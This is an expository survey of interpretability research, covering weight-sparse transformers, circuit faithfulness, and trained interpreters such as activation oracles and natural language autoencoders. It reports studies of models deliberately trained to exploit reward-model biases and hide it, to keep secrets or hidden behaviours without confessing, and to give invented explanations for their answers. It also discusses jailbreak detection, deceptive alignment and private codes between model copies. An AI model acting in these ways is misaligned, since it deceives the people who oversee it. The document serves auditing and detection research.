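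Korznikov and colleagues see the model mainly as a test for other methods, because its true units are known. They trained a transcoder and an SAE on one of its layers and compared the directions each learned with those the neurons write. The average cosine similarity with the true directions was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. This supports using transcoders to trace circuits, although the comparison may favour them because the model has the same form as a transcoder.

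### Bridges to existing models

A readable model trained on Python code does not explain the models people use. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one through *bridges*, small networks placed before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

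Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model and the bridges together. The conversions had to be accurate in both directions, and mixed runs, which start in one model and cross to the other partway through, had to give nearly the same output as the dense model. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to assign each block to one model or the other, but they trained only on runs with a single crossing.

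They tested the bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave the dense model code containing a double-quoted string. They took the quote type channel in the sparse model, calculated how its value would differ for a single-quoted string, and sent this difference through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon, and the dense model's output moved in the expected direction, but by a smaller amount.

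These results show that the dense model represents the type of quote and that a bridge can find the representation, but not that the dense model computes it with the same circuit. People also had to pick the channels by hand. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It describes making the attention in an already trained model sparser, and in GPT-2 the new circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%. The low overlap is acceptable for the paper's goal, which is to have the model reorganise itself into simpler circuits, but it would be a problem for anyone who wants to explain the original model.

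Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate a weight matrix W in an existing model as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few. Researchers can score and remove these units as they would SAE features. The method matched the accuracy of transcoders with under 1% of the data. Yan and colleagues applied it to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. They replaced every attention and MLP matrix at once only in GPT-2 small, which took some extra training.

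### Can a readable circuit be wrong?

A pruned circuit differs from the original model because most of the network is frozen. The search for nodes to freeze can find a combination that gives the right answer by a route the full model never takes. In an invented example, one node raises the logit gap for the right answer by 4 and another lowers it by 3, for a total of 1. A circuit that keeps the first node and freezes the second at zero has a gap of 4. This circuit is smaller and scores better than the full model, but it omits a node that matters in the original. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) makes a similar point, that freezing nodes at zero or at their average can produce circuits that reflect how a network compensates for damage.

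In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested how far this affects weight-sparse models. The researcher trained new ones on simple stories and confirmed OpenAI's main result, since the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one and the circuits looked readable. But the pruned circuits failed several checks:

- **A nonsense task.** The prompts were sentences like "when Rita …,", which the model would normally continue with "she". The researcher instead asked for "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The normal version of the task needed about 10.
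- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and gets away with it because the values it copies are large only for names.
- **Changed meanings.** One node tells questions apart from statements in the pruned circuit, but not in the full model.
- **Wrong generalisation.** On prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the answer is "him". The researcher pruned on prompts that name one man and one woman, where a circuit can succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Many of 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right.

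The last result is the most serious, because anyone who relied on such a circuit would wrongly predict the model's behavior on new prompts. However, the researcher froze nodes at zero, while OpenAI froze them at averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The researcher criticizes only the pruning method and does not reject weight-sparse training.

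In OpenAI's paper, Gao and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism. They admit that their circuits are "not fully faithful" by the strictest standard, under which any irrelevant node could take any value it normally takes without affecting the result. They argue that freezing nodes at their averages should usually hurt a circuit's performance, so a good score is unlikely to be an accident. The nonsense task weakens this argument, because a search can look for the rare cases in which freezing nodes helps. They also showed that removing a circuit's nodes ruins the full model's performance on the task. This shows that the nodes matter, but they could still play a different role from the one in the explanation. The prediction about long nested lists is stronger evidence, because it came true in the full model.

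Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to build the stricter test into their method. They split the weights of an existing dense model into simple parts. On each input, the output has to stay nearly the same when they remove any combination of the supposedly unneeded parts, including combinations that a program picks to change the output as much as possible. In the invented example, removing or restoring the second node changes the logit gap by 3, so a circuit that left it out would fail the test. They have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

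### Explaining individual weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a language model could explain when a single weight matters. They considered all the kinds of text a model was trained on, rather than starting from a task.

For each weight, a program sets the weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads these passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to describe when the weight matters. The program tests each function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function says it matters, and measuring how much of the damage this repairs:

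recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the function is true − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

It then keeps the weight only where the function is false, and calls the result the *inverse*. A function that describes the weight well has a recovery near 100% and an inverse near 0%. To pass, a function must have a recovery of at least 75% and an inverse of at most 25%, and be true for no more than half of all tokens. For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse model matters when the current token is "import" or "from". That function had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

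The researchers tested a sample of nonzero MLP weights from four models. In the strictest test, the description also had to hold reliably across ten new text samples.

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
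| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The replication's two models of simple stories are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The share of reliably explained weights is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier version of the work, reported shares of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the single test on new text. Those figures are considerably lower under the stricter test.

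Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but that count includes weights that are zero. At least 85% of the nonzero weights they sampled have no reliable explanation yet. The explanations describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most only check for particular tokens. The researchers call the results a lower bound because explanations of this kind can't easily express meanings or track long stretches of text.

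Their results show some benefit from computation. Stronger language models explained more weights, and the choice of model changed the pass rate by up to about 30 percentage points. Writing more than about 100 functions per weight made little difference.

### Who would pay for a sparse model?

Weight sparsity fits Sutton's advice in one way, since training finds the circuit for matching quotation marks without anyone specifying it. But the constraint is there to make the model readable, and a competitor can drop it. If training a dense model took $1 million of compute, a sparse model of the same ability would take $100 million to $1 billion at the current ratio, and would also cost more to run. A developer with that budget could train a far more capable dense model instead. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by one of the paper's authors,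 calls the expense a "terrible cost" and describes the need to train special models as a downside.

Gao and colleagues therefore propose using sparse models as research tools. They would like to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, hoping that the same circuit patterns appear in dense models. Another option is to train a sparse model, bridged to a dense one, only on an important subject such as deception. Neither approach would require replacing the models people use.

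It is unclear whether circuits for complex behaviours would still be readable. When Gao announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, pointed out that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues also expect complex behaviours to have very large circuits, and think people may need automated interpretability to understand them.

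Ordinary models may also be easier to read than proponents of sparse training assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the MLP neurons of dense models are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they trace circuits through those neurons. If methods that need little compute can find small circuits in dense models, spending 100 times as much compute on a sparse model makes sense only if its circuits are more faithful, which remains uncertain after the replication.

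## Can one AI model be trained to explain another?

A person still has to interpret a sparse model or an attribution graph. Researchers sometimes give this task to a language model, as in automated labelling, but they normally use one built for other purposes. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the study of the Mary sentences and now works at Transluce, proposes training a model specifically for interpretability, an approach he calls scalable end-to-end interpretability.

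Steinhardt proposes training AI assistants to explain other models as a way past a disagreement in the field. Some researchers want a full understanding of a network (ambitious interpretability), while others want to solve specific safety tasks with whatever method works (pragmatic interpretability). Steinhardt thinks the ambitious approach is indirect and perhaps impossible, and that the pragmatic one pays too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. He suggests that researchers choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding the neurons that switch a behaviour on and off. They would then train the assistant on a large amount of data and design it so that people can extract what it has learned.

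Steinhardt thinks this fits the bitter lesson better than other approaches, because researchers can improve the assistant by adding data and compute. But if the assistant can do its training task without using the network's internals, more training will only improve whatever shortcut it has found.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Steinhardt's own example is the Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD). Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained one to explain Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It works in four steps:

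1. Llama reads a text, and a program records its activation a at layer 15 for each token.
2. An encoder scores each activation against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 highest scores.
3. The encoder converts those 16 scores back into a list of numbers, a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b), where W₁, W₂ and b are learned.
4. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a LoRA adapter, receives these lists along with a question in ordinary language, and answers it.

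The encoder produces its list of concepts without receiving the question, so the list has to be useful for many questions. The decoder answers from this list instead of the original activations, so a person can look up the few concepts its answers depend on.

Training has two stages. The first uses passages of web text, each cut into three 16-token pieces. Llama reads the first two, the encoder compresses Llama's activations on the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. No labels are needed, so examples are practically unlimited. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as their marital status.

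Huang and colleagues trained PCDs on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. The decoder's predictions improved steadily, while the concepts' automated labelling scores rose until they began to level off at around 100 million tokens. With fewer than 36 million tokens, the concepts scored better than SAE features trained on the same text. With more, SAEs with 50 active features overtook them, and increasing the number of active concepts in the PCD did not help. SAEs trained to preserve Llama's predictions, instead of its activations, levelled off too. The researchers suspect that this kind of training goal may be too easy to keep driving improvement. A plateau at around 100 million tokens is early for a method meant to scale, given that OpenAI trained its GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion.

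The researchers used the 72-million-token version for their main tests. In one, they asked Llama for a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and slipped the answer into the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". Asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder, reading Llama's activations, was much more likely to reveal the hint. In another test, the decoder had to recognise that a jailbreak was about to get dangerous instructions out of Llama. On a jailbreak that disguised the request as a lesson in a student's dream, it succeeded 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled its success, so the readable list was losing information the decoder needed.

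The list of active concepts is supposed to let people check the decoder's surprising answers. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it typically cited the user's safety, but the decoder attributed the refusals to legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as corroboration, but the same label covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active for many other reasons. They have better evidence from an arithmetic error, in which Llama judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

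### Activation oracles

The PCD is one of several *trained interpreters*, which differ mainly in what they learn to do.

| Interpreter | What it learns to do | What supplies the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Answer questions about a model's instructions | The instructions |
| Activation oracle | The same, plus classify text and guess nearby words | Labelled datasets and the text itself |
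| PCD | Predict the words that come next | The text |
| Natural language autoencoder | Describe an activation so that another model can rebuild it | The activation |
| Self-explaining model | Predict or explain its own computations | Experiments on the model |

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024. They gave a language model a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second copy of the model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations. They knew the right answers from the system prompt.

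*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used the same basic method with a broader training set of about a million examples. It added seven datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the oracle sees activations from a few tokens and predicts the words before or after them. Training took only 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

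The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One model, for example, played Taboo, giving hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four such auditing tasks, it matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind. Its training data included no activations from models with secrets, so it had learned something general about reading activations.

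More data and more varied data both helped. Ten of twelve combinations of model and test gave their best results with the full mixture, and the other two were within the margin of error. Adding the word-guessing task improved most scores even with the number of examples held at 400,000. This supports Steinhardt's expectation that such interpreters will improve with scale.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) that much of the improvement still came from better questions. They thought LatentQA's questions encouraged vague answers and guessing, because the answers were often hard to recover from the activations. They instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. It had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations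 there. They also trained on text the model had written itself, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers and made the activations stronger relative to the oracle's other inputs.

On Bauer and colleagues' own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single step, 0.066, came from the new questions. They nevertheless call the gains in capability "marginal" and think the main benefit is that the answers are more specific and contain fewer made-up claims. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks usually matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. They also warn that, although the word-guessing task has "a very strong scaling law", lower error on it does not always make an oracle more useful.

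### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles need questions with known answers. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method from Anthropic that does without them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall shape as an SAE, but its code is a passage of text. One model, the *verbaliser* V, writes a description of an activation h, and another, the *reconstructor* R, tries to recover the activation from the description alone:

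loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. Gradients cannot pass through written words, so the verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's NLAs for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation more accurately.

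The loss does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into gibberish while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. The variance explained grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor.

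To test whether the descriptions track something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the rabbit couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the description of the activation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to the model's real activation. In about half of the attempts, the model ended the couplet with a mouse or a house, though some of the lines were odd.

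The most impressive result comes from an auditing exercise. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes because the documents claim that reward models give such recipes higher scores. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find the cause of this behaviour without seeing any training data when they had an NLA. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. SAEs, for example, showed features for individual habits but none for reward-model bias.

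NLAs take a lot of compute to run and train. An NLA generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. Training the NLA for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, not counting the first stage, which used Claude's summaries.

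More training does not reliably make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked an NLA for Qwen3-8B on several tests related to auditing. Every score improved sharply during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the method the model used on a maths problem or the period in which a book was written. They suggest that the verbaliser may replace details that matter to an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more. SAEs and transcoders showed the same mismatch between reconstruction and usefulness.

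*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the concern that a description could even identify an activation without explaining it. For example, quoting the text that produced an activation would greatly help the reconstructor but tell an auditor nothing new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find some quoting, but it does not dominate, partly because the descriptions are shorter than the texts.

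### Models that explain themselves

Researchers can also train a model to explain its own computations. Belinda Li and colleagues, including Steinhardt, trained language models to describe what their own SAE features represent and to predict the effects of patching their own activations. They found that a model explains its own computations better than a different model does.

Other researchers train models to predict their own behaviour, usually by planting a hint in a question and asking the model whether its answer would change without the hint. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts found that one such method raised scores by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

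Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a more varied training set with a system called CHIVE. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and flags surprising responses. An AI agent then edits each flagged prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread what a short program would do in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Each investigation cost about $1–2.

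The researchers trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially on new investigations, including some with prompts from an unfamiliar source, and on planted hints, which were not in the training data. Training them to explain their behaviour in open-ended language gave weaker, mixed results. Predicting that an edit matters is useful, but it does not show which internal parts produce the behaviour.

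### Agents that run the experiments

The agent in CHIVE experiments on prompts and never looks inside the model. Other agents can use interpretability tools, and auditing exercises test whether the tools help them. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues gave agents five tools for examining a model's internals and five that only needed prompts. The best internal tool scored 4% on Taboo, which is the result the activation oracle improved on. On another task, finding an encoded instruction that a model was secretly following, the best internal tool succeeded 52% of the time and the oracle 59%. Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers found that agents could uncover the hidden bias in the chocolate-loving Haiku with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but not with one trained on other text.

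In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

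| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

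The best-performing tools only varied the prompts. Tools that examine or change activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models, but they made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations and often hurt performance when the training against confession was stronger. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which some tools revealed useful evidence when tested alone, but the agent under-used them, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might do better.

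These exercises all use models that researchers deliberately altered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used CHIVE to test the tools on behaviour that arose naturally. An agent received a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The result held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies, even after an AI system spent a night optimising how the predictors used the tools.

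The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. A description of one activation covers what the model represents at that point, but finding what caused the behaviour requires changing something and comparing the results, as patching does. The test allowed only reading, whereas anyone with the model could make the edit and see what happens, so the result does not show that trained interpreters are useless.

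### Are the answers true?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that activation oracles, a type of interpreter model, frequently guess wrong and answer even when they are unsure. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question ten times and accepting only answers that recur at least eight times. On Taboo, the oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. With the safeguard, it answered only 19.4% of the questions but was right on 94.3% of those. Out of 1,000 questions, that means 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. The method works well when it is acceptable to leave about four in five questions unanswered.

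NLAs also make many false claims about the text they describe, though their claims about its general subject are more reliable than specific ones. Given a passage on Korean history, an NLA may name a source that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that, for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, descriptions include more unsupported details as training continues. The studies used different models and measures, so both results could be right, but neither suggests that more training of the same kind will solve the problem.

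Chen thinks descriptions gain unsupported details partly because the loss rewards a single best guess. Suppose an activation is just one number. One description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often. Another fits 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 equally often otherwise. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the loss favours neither description, although they describe different situations. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for predicting the whole range of activations that fit it, which slowed the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing instead used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This worked when done briefly at the end of training, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague and hedged.

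These checks cover only claims about the text, because researchers can verify those directly. Auditors care more about claims about what the model is thinking, which researchers must test indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLA's claims about whether Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the NLA's mentions of testing fell or stayed the same. Steering the model towards or away from the idea moved the mentions in the expected direction. They conclude that the mentions are useful for comparing conditions but do not measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

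An interpreter might also recover the text from the activations and then answer from the text, which researchers call *text inversion*. Its answer may be right but provide no information beyond what reading the text would. Tests such as Taboo avoid this problem because the secret never appears in the prompt. In an early run, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the text alone, and it performed about as well as their oracle. They do not consider this run strong evidence, but the comparison is important and few of these studies make it.

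The training questions also shape the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10% either way. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which reduced their accuracy on one test for flattery to 50%, the level of chance. Their scores for "Yes" and "No" still distinguished the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. NLAs take no questions, but their training starts from summaries by Claude, which the researchers asked to imagine what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of each text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. An NLA's descriptions may therefore partly reflect what Claude assumes language models think about.

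The interpreter is also a large neural network that nobody understands, and explaining it would take another interpreter or a circuit analysis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbaliser "fundamentally a black box". They cannot tell which part of an activation led to which sentence, and the verbaliser might make inferences that the activation does not contain. PCDs partly address this, because a person can inspect the concepts the decoder received. But that person has to trust the concept labels and cannot see how the decoder used the concepts.

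The interpreter is also usually a copy of the model it explains. In the audit of Haiku, the researchers started the NLA from the altered model, so the verbaliser had already learned the content of the invented documents about reward models. When it described a chocolate recipe as an example of reward-model bias, it may have been drawing on those documents as well as on the activation. The activation oracles are a cleaner test because the researchers trained them on the original models and then applied them to altered copies whose secrets the oracles had never learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say NLAs also seem to transfer between versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully.

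Two copies of one model could also develop a private code that carries information beyond the words' ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

It is harder to test whether a copy of a deceptive model would describe that model's activations honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it might, because training rewards the copy for capturing as much of the activation as possible. An unrelated interpreter would be safer, but Li and colleagues' finding suggests that it would also be less accurate.

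## Must an explanation end in human understanding?

The main reply to the bitter-lesson argument is that people need to understand explanations of AI systems in order to judge and correct the systems. Even when a trained interpreter answers in ordinary language, somebody still has to read the answer and decide what to do about it. Human memory and reading speed do not improve when computation gets cheaper, so at least one step of interpretability stays slow, however much compute goes into the others.

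If the reply is right, it limits the bitter lesson without refuting it. Programs could still find the features, trace the connections and write the labels, but they could not increase the number of explanations a person can absorb in a day. Sutton's examples did not have this limit, since a chess program can win without anyone understanding its moves.

The weakest part of the reply is the claim that people need an explanation to judge a system. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to break down as the stakes rise. Barez and colleagues also argue that behavioural tests are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while pursuing other aims. People therefore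 need explanations most when a model's behaviour could mislead them.

### How much does a person need to understand?

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, takes the most demanding position. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, for two reasons. The first is that this understanding would make problems easier to diagnose. He compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a confusing and sometimes misleading picture. A debugger shows the programmer at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks this matters most when competing hypotheses can't be told apart by the model's behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming.

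His other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. A developer who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes will break it. One commenter on Gao's post adds that training a model against a warning signal gives it an incentive to hide the signal. The commenter thinks full understanding might be more robust to this, because developers could correct the cause instead.

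Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the field can measure its progress. One of his tests replaces a model's real activations with activations predicted from written explanations, then checks whether the model performs as well as before. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also report mostly negative results from their earlier attempt at such a replacement.

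Steinhardt requires less human understanding. He values sparse features because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. He is content for an AI assistant to have the complete understanding, as long as people can extract what it has learned and test its claims. He also suggests rewarding the assistant based on how well a person does a task using its answers, with another language model standing in for the person.

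For Arora, an explanation only has to predict what the network does, and need not recover the true mechanism. This standard is useful because predictions are easy to score, and a developer who can predict which requests a model will mishandle can block them. But two explanations can predict equally well on the inputs researchers tried and differ on others. In the replication of the weight-sparse work, many pruned circuits chose the right pronoun when a sentence named a man and a woman, then failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. Somebody who knew how those circuits worked could have predicted the failure. Prediction is therefore hard to separate from knowledge of the mechanism on unfamiliar inputs, where Gao expects understanding to be most useful.

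### Testing explanations on people

*Simulatability* measures whether an explanation helps somebody predict a model:

simulatability = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

If a person correctly guesses 60 of a model's 100 answers unaided and 75 after reading an explanation, the explanation's simulatability is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the unaided score is necessary because many answers are easy to guess without an explanation, such as Paris when the model is asked for the capital of France.

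Researchers often test explanations on a model instead of a person. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) describes training a second model to predict the first one's outputs with the help of explanations, and cites earlier work in which such scores correlated with people's ratings of how useful the explanations were. But the score can be misleading, because an explanation such as "the reviewer sounds delighted" may give away the answer without revealing anything about how the model works. Longer explanations also give the second model more text to learn from, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) holds the number of distinct tokens equal across types of explanation.

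Few studies involve human participants, and the main ones test single units. In Paulo and Belrose's test, a person sees five short passages, four of which activate a given SAE feature, and has to pick out the fifth. They give the person no written label because, they argue, people can grasp some features intuitively without being able to sum them up in words.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, on 56 features from a language model with 135 million parameters. They were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time on the passages with the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, though it scored lower than they did on most features. They see this as good news, since it suggests that language models are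 not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to notice. But they are experts in SAEs and had designed the test, and the model was tiny.

Zimmermann and colleagues ran a much larger study, on image models. Crowd workers learned what a unit responds to from ordinary photographs and were right about 80% of the time. Synthetic images, which a program had optimised to activate the unit strongly, helped people less than the photographs did in every model the researchers tried them on. The program used its computation to raise the unit's activation, which turned out to be a poor substitute for helping a person understand the unit.

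Neither study shows whether people can use a circuit. A proper test on the Mary sentences would have one group read an account of the 26 heads, then ask that group and another that had not read it to predict when GPT-2 small gives the wrong name. Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit that an extra mention of Mary would cause errors, but they did not compare their predictions with those of people who had never seen the circuit. Such tests are hard to find for circuits or attribution graphs, so the claim that these help people understand a model rests mostly on the judgement of the researchers who made them.

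### Does a short explanation lose the cases that matter?

The best length for an explanation depends on what the reader wants to do with it. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes simulated readers with limited or unlimited mental effort. Sparse explanations were best for predicting a model's output under time pressure, but without that pressure, more faithful explanations that took the reader more work did equally well. The faithful explanations were best for finding out whether a model used a forbidden feature.

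Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a more general form of this problem in AI Frontiers. An explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of the edge cases, where the risks often arise. Suppose a model follows a simple rule on 999 out of 1,000 requests and does something harmful on the other one. An explanation that states only the rule is 99.9% accurate but omits the harmful behavior an auditor is looking for.

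Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining something leads people to look for general patterns, so they may overlook the exceptions. Their example from AI is a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. On a different dataset, different kinds of sentence activated it most strongly. Potts hears an even stronger claim from sceptics, that faithful explanations must grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are useless to people. He accepts that current methods may not deliver enough insight, and hopes that researchers will find better ones.

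The objection is convincing against a short summary of a whole model, but an explanation of a single rare event can be short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests measuring an explanation's length by counting the bits needed to describe which SAE features are active. With a dictionary of 16 million features, naming one takes about 24 bits, so naming the 32 that might be active on a token takes 768. Adding 8 bits for the strength of each feature brings the total to 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. A kilobyte, the limit Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest for a whole model, would describe the active features on eight tokens.

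These descriptions are short only because they rely on a large dictionary of features. The reader has to know or look up what each feature means, and the dictionary has to contain the right ones. Gaps in the dictionary probably explain why the attribution graph for Haiku's refusal of the garbled request was so uninformative, and a reader with unlimited patience would have learned no more from it. More computation can fill some of those gaps, but the amount required is large, as described earlier.

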